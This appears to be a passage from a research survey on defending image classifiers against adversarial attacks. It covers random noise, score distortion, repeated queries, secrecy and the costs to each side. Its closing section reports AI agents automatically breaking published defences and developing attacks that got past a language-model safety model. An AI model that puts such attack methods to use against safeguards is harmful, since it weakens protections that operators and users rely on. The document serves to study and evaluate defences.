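Attackers can adapt by repeating queries. With 200,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image, the label-only attack succeeded on 46.6% of images when it sent each query 20 times, and on 31.0% when it sent each query once. With 10,000 queries, repetition made the attack less successful. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that other attacks gain from repetition even without extra queries, against a defence that adds noise inside the network.

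Attackers can also take larger steps. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that earlier tests overestimated the protection from small noise because they left out this option. They tuned the step size and the number of repeats for each attack. The table gives the share of attempts that failed for the most effective of six attacks on each system, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255).

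| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacks that failed | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 96.6% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary model with noise | 93.6% | 5.0% | 73.0% | 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained model | 89.5% | 47.6% | 61.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarially trained model with noise | 87.4% | 73.0% | 58.2% | 38.6% |

Noise alone hardly protects an ordinary model from an attacker who chooses the best of these attacks. Noise adds 23 to 25 points to an adversarially trained model, partly because such a model tolerates stronger noise. But this added protection works only against attackers who have to learn from queries. Byun and colleagues also tried an attack that takes its search directions from two public networks, and noise alone did not stop it effectively. Noise and adversarial training together reduced the attack's success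 rate from 100% to 42.4%.

Some defences change the reported scores instead of the image. Fu, Guo and Luo (*Dashed Line Defense*, 2026) tested AAA, a leading defence of this kind, which distorts the scores so that following them often takes the attacker the wrong way. AAA kept 61.7% accuracy on ImageNet under an ordinary query attack, but 41.5% when the attacker reversed direction each time progress stalled. Their own replacement held up better in their tests. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, 2026) choose the scores so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one.

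None of these three methods changes the predicted label, so every image that fools the base model also fools the defended system. They can slow a search that relies on scores, but can't stop reused images or attacks that need only labels.

### Attackers who know the defence but not its random draws

An attacker who knows how a random defence works can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to find perturbations that succeed on most random draws. Such attacks have removed most of the reported gains from random transformations. An attacker who can try again may also benefit from a perturbation that usually fails. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this advantage the "Nag Factor".

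If an image fools the system with probability *q* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

With *q* = 10% and 20 tries, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| Tries | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99.5% |

A defender can't work out the risk from repeated attempts using average accuracy alone. Suppose a system classifies 90% of attacked images correctly on average. If every image has a 10% chance of fooling it on each try, only 12% of images will be classified correctly 20 times in a row. If one image in ten always fools it and the others never do, the figure stays at 90%. Real systems fall in between. In Collaert and colleagues' test of DiffPure, average accuracy was 40.6%, and 17.7% of images stayed correct in all ten submissions. If every image had carried the same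 risk, only about 0.01% would have stayed correct.

A majority vote over several draws makes an image that fools few of them even less likely to succeed. With five draws per answer, an image that fools 10% of draws fools the vote less than 1% of the time, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries falls from 88% to 16%. But the vote helps an attacker whose image fools more than half the draws. It also multiplies the computation, and Qin and colleagues point out that it gives query attackers a steadier signal.

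Lucas and colleagues recommend using the same random draws every time, so that a repeated image always gets the same answer. They compared fixed and fresh draws for randomised smoothing by repeatedly submitting unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images. Even with 100 noisy copies per prediction, smoothing with fresh draws eventually misclassified more images than smoothing with fixed draws. Under PGD, the two were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more copies.

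Fixing the noise hurt DiffPure more. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and using three matched fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoiser, but 21 points is still a large loss. The attack was also weak. Attacks using exact gradients later reduced accuracy with fresh noise to about 43%, so the gap between fresh and fixed noise might be different under a stronger attack.

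### Attackers with full access

If the attacker knows the random draws, a randomised defence behaves like a fixed one, and resubmitting an input makes no difference. Defences without randomness are always in this position. On adversarially trained models, the flip-and-crop ensemble still gained about two points when the attack targeted the complete system, while the five defences that Croce and colleagues tested gave no gain.

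### How much is secrecy worth?

Javeri and colleagues argue that it is often unrealistic to assume attackers have full access to a model behind a remote interface. Qin and colleagues add that companies usually hide the training data too, which makes a good substitute model hard to build. *PubDef* (2023) describes the most favourable case for the defender, in which attackers have only public models and can't send exploratory queries. This case suits tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a single failed attempt can expose the attacker, and it would also rule out the 20 retries.

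Attackers often start from public models. The testing platform *RedPhys* (2026) computes most of its gradient-based image attacks on three public CLIP models and then tries the results on other systems. This supports testing defences against images computed on a different model, but the *RedPhys* attacks use 300 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255. Many tests of CLIP defences use ten steps and budgets of 1/255 or 4/255, and these settings are too weak to represent even this attacker.

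Under Kerckhoffs's principle, by contrast, a system should stay secure even when its design is known. An operator can replace a leaked key in a moment but may need months to replace a leaked defence. Attackers can also learn about a defence from outside. For example, they can detect randomness by sending the same input several times and comparing the answers, as *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) points out. Fu and colleagues say AAA failed because its designers underestimated how attackers would adapt.

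The two sides disagree less if defenders report robustness both against attackers who know the defence and against those who don't, because the difference shows how much the defence depends on secrecy. The latent ensemble's robustness was about three points lower when the attacker knew the defence, while that of ATAC, one of the CLIP defences, was about 70 points lower. An operator could reasonably rely on the higher figure if failed attempts have serious consequences for the attacker and the design is hard to discover. For a public service that allows unlimited attempts, the lower figure is the better guide, though even that is an upper bound on robustness.

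### What each side pays

A defender has to process every input, while an attacker can choose which images are worth attacking. Lao and colleagues report that a 100-step attack takes eight times as long when it accounts for their defence. If a service receives a million images a day and runs nine copies of each, the defence adds eight million passes through the network every day. A 100-step attack through all nine copies takes about as long as 2,700 passes, if computing a gradient takes three times as long as a prediction. With the compute that the defence adds in one day, an attacker could attack nearly 3,000 images.

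Random noise takes the defender much less work and compute, since it needs one line of code and no extra passes through the model. But it may add few queries to a successful attack. On ImageNet, the most effective attack in Qin and colleagues' test needed 77 queries on average against the ordinary model, and 82 when it succeeded against the model with noise. It needed about 1,300 against the adversarially trained model with noise. Operators can also limit queries or look for long runs of similar images, but they must store and search a long history to catch an attacker who waits between queries.

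Adaptive attacks used to be limited mainly by expert time. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to break an image defence was for a person to write attack code, and running it took little computation. AI agents can now write some of this code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the source code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defence's accuracy below half its clean accuracy. The last two rows of the table come from the later conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

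| Agent | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The earlier experiments cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest cost, which works out to about $4 per success. Many of the agents' failures had little to do with the robustness of the defences. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. A 100% success rate is also not a realistic target, since the best adversarially trained models keep more than three quarters of their clean accuracy under attack.

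These results are from 2025, and current agents can probably do better. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed new attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one safety model, they succeeded on up to 80% of test requests, compared with at most 50% for the earlier methods. *Claudini* didn't test image defences. In both projects the agents had full access to their target, so they make it easier to attack a known design but don't help an attacker discover a secret one. The designers of a defence also have full access and can run such agents against it before publishing.
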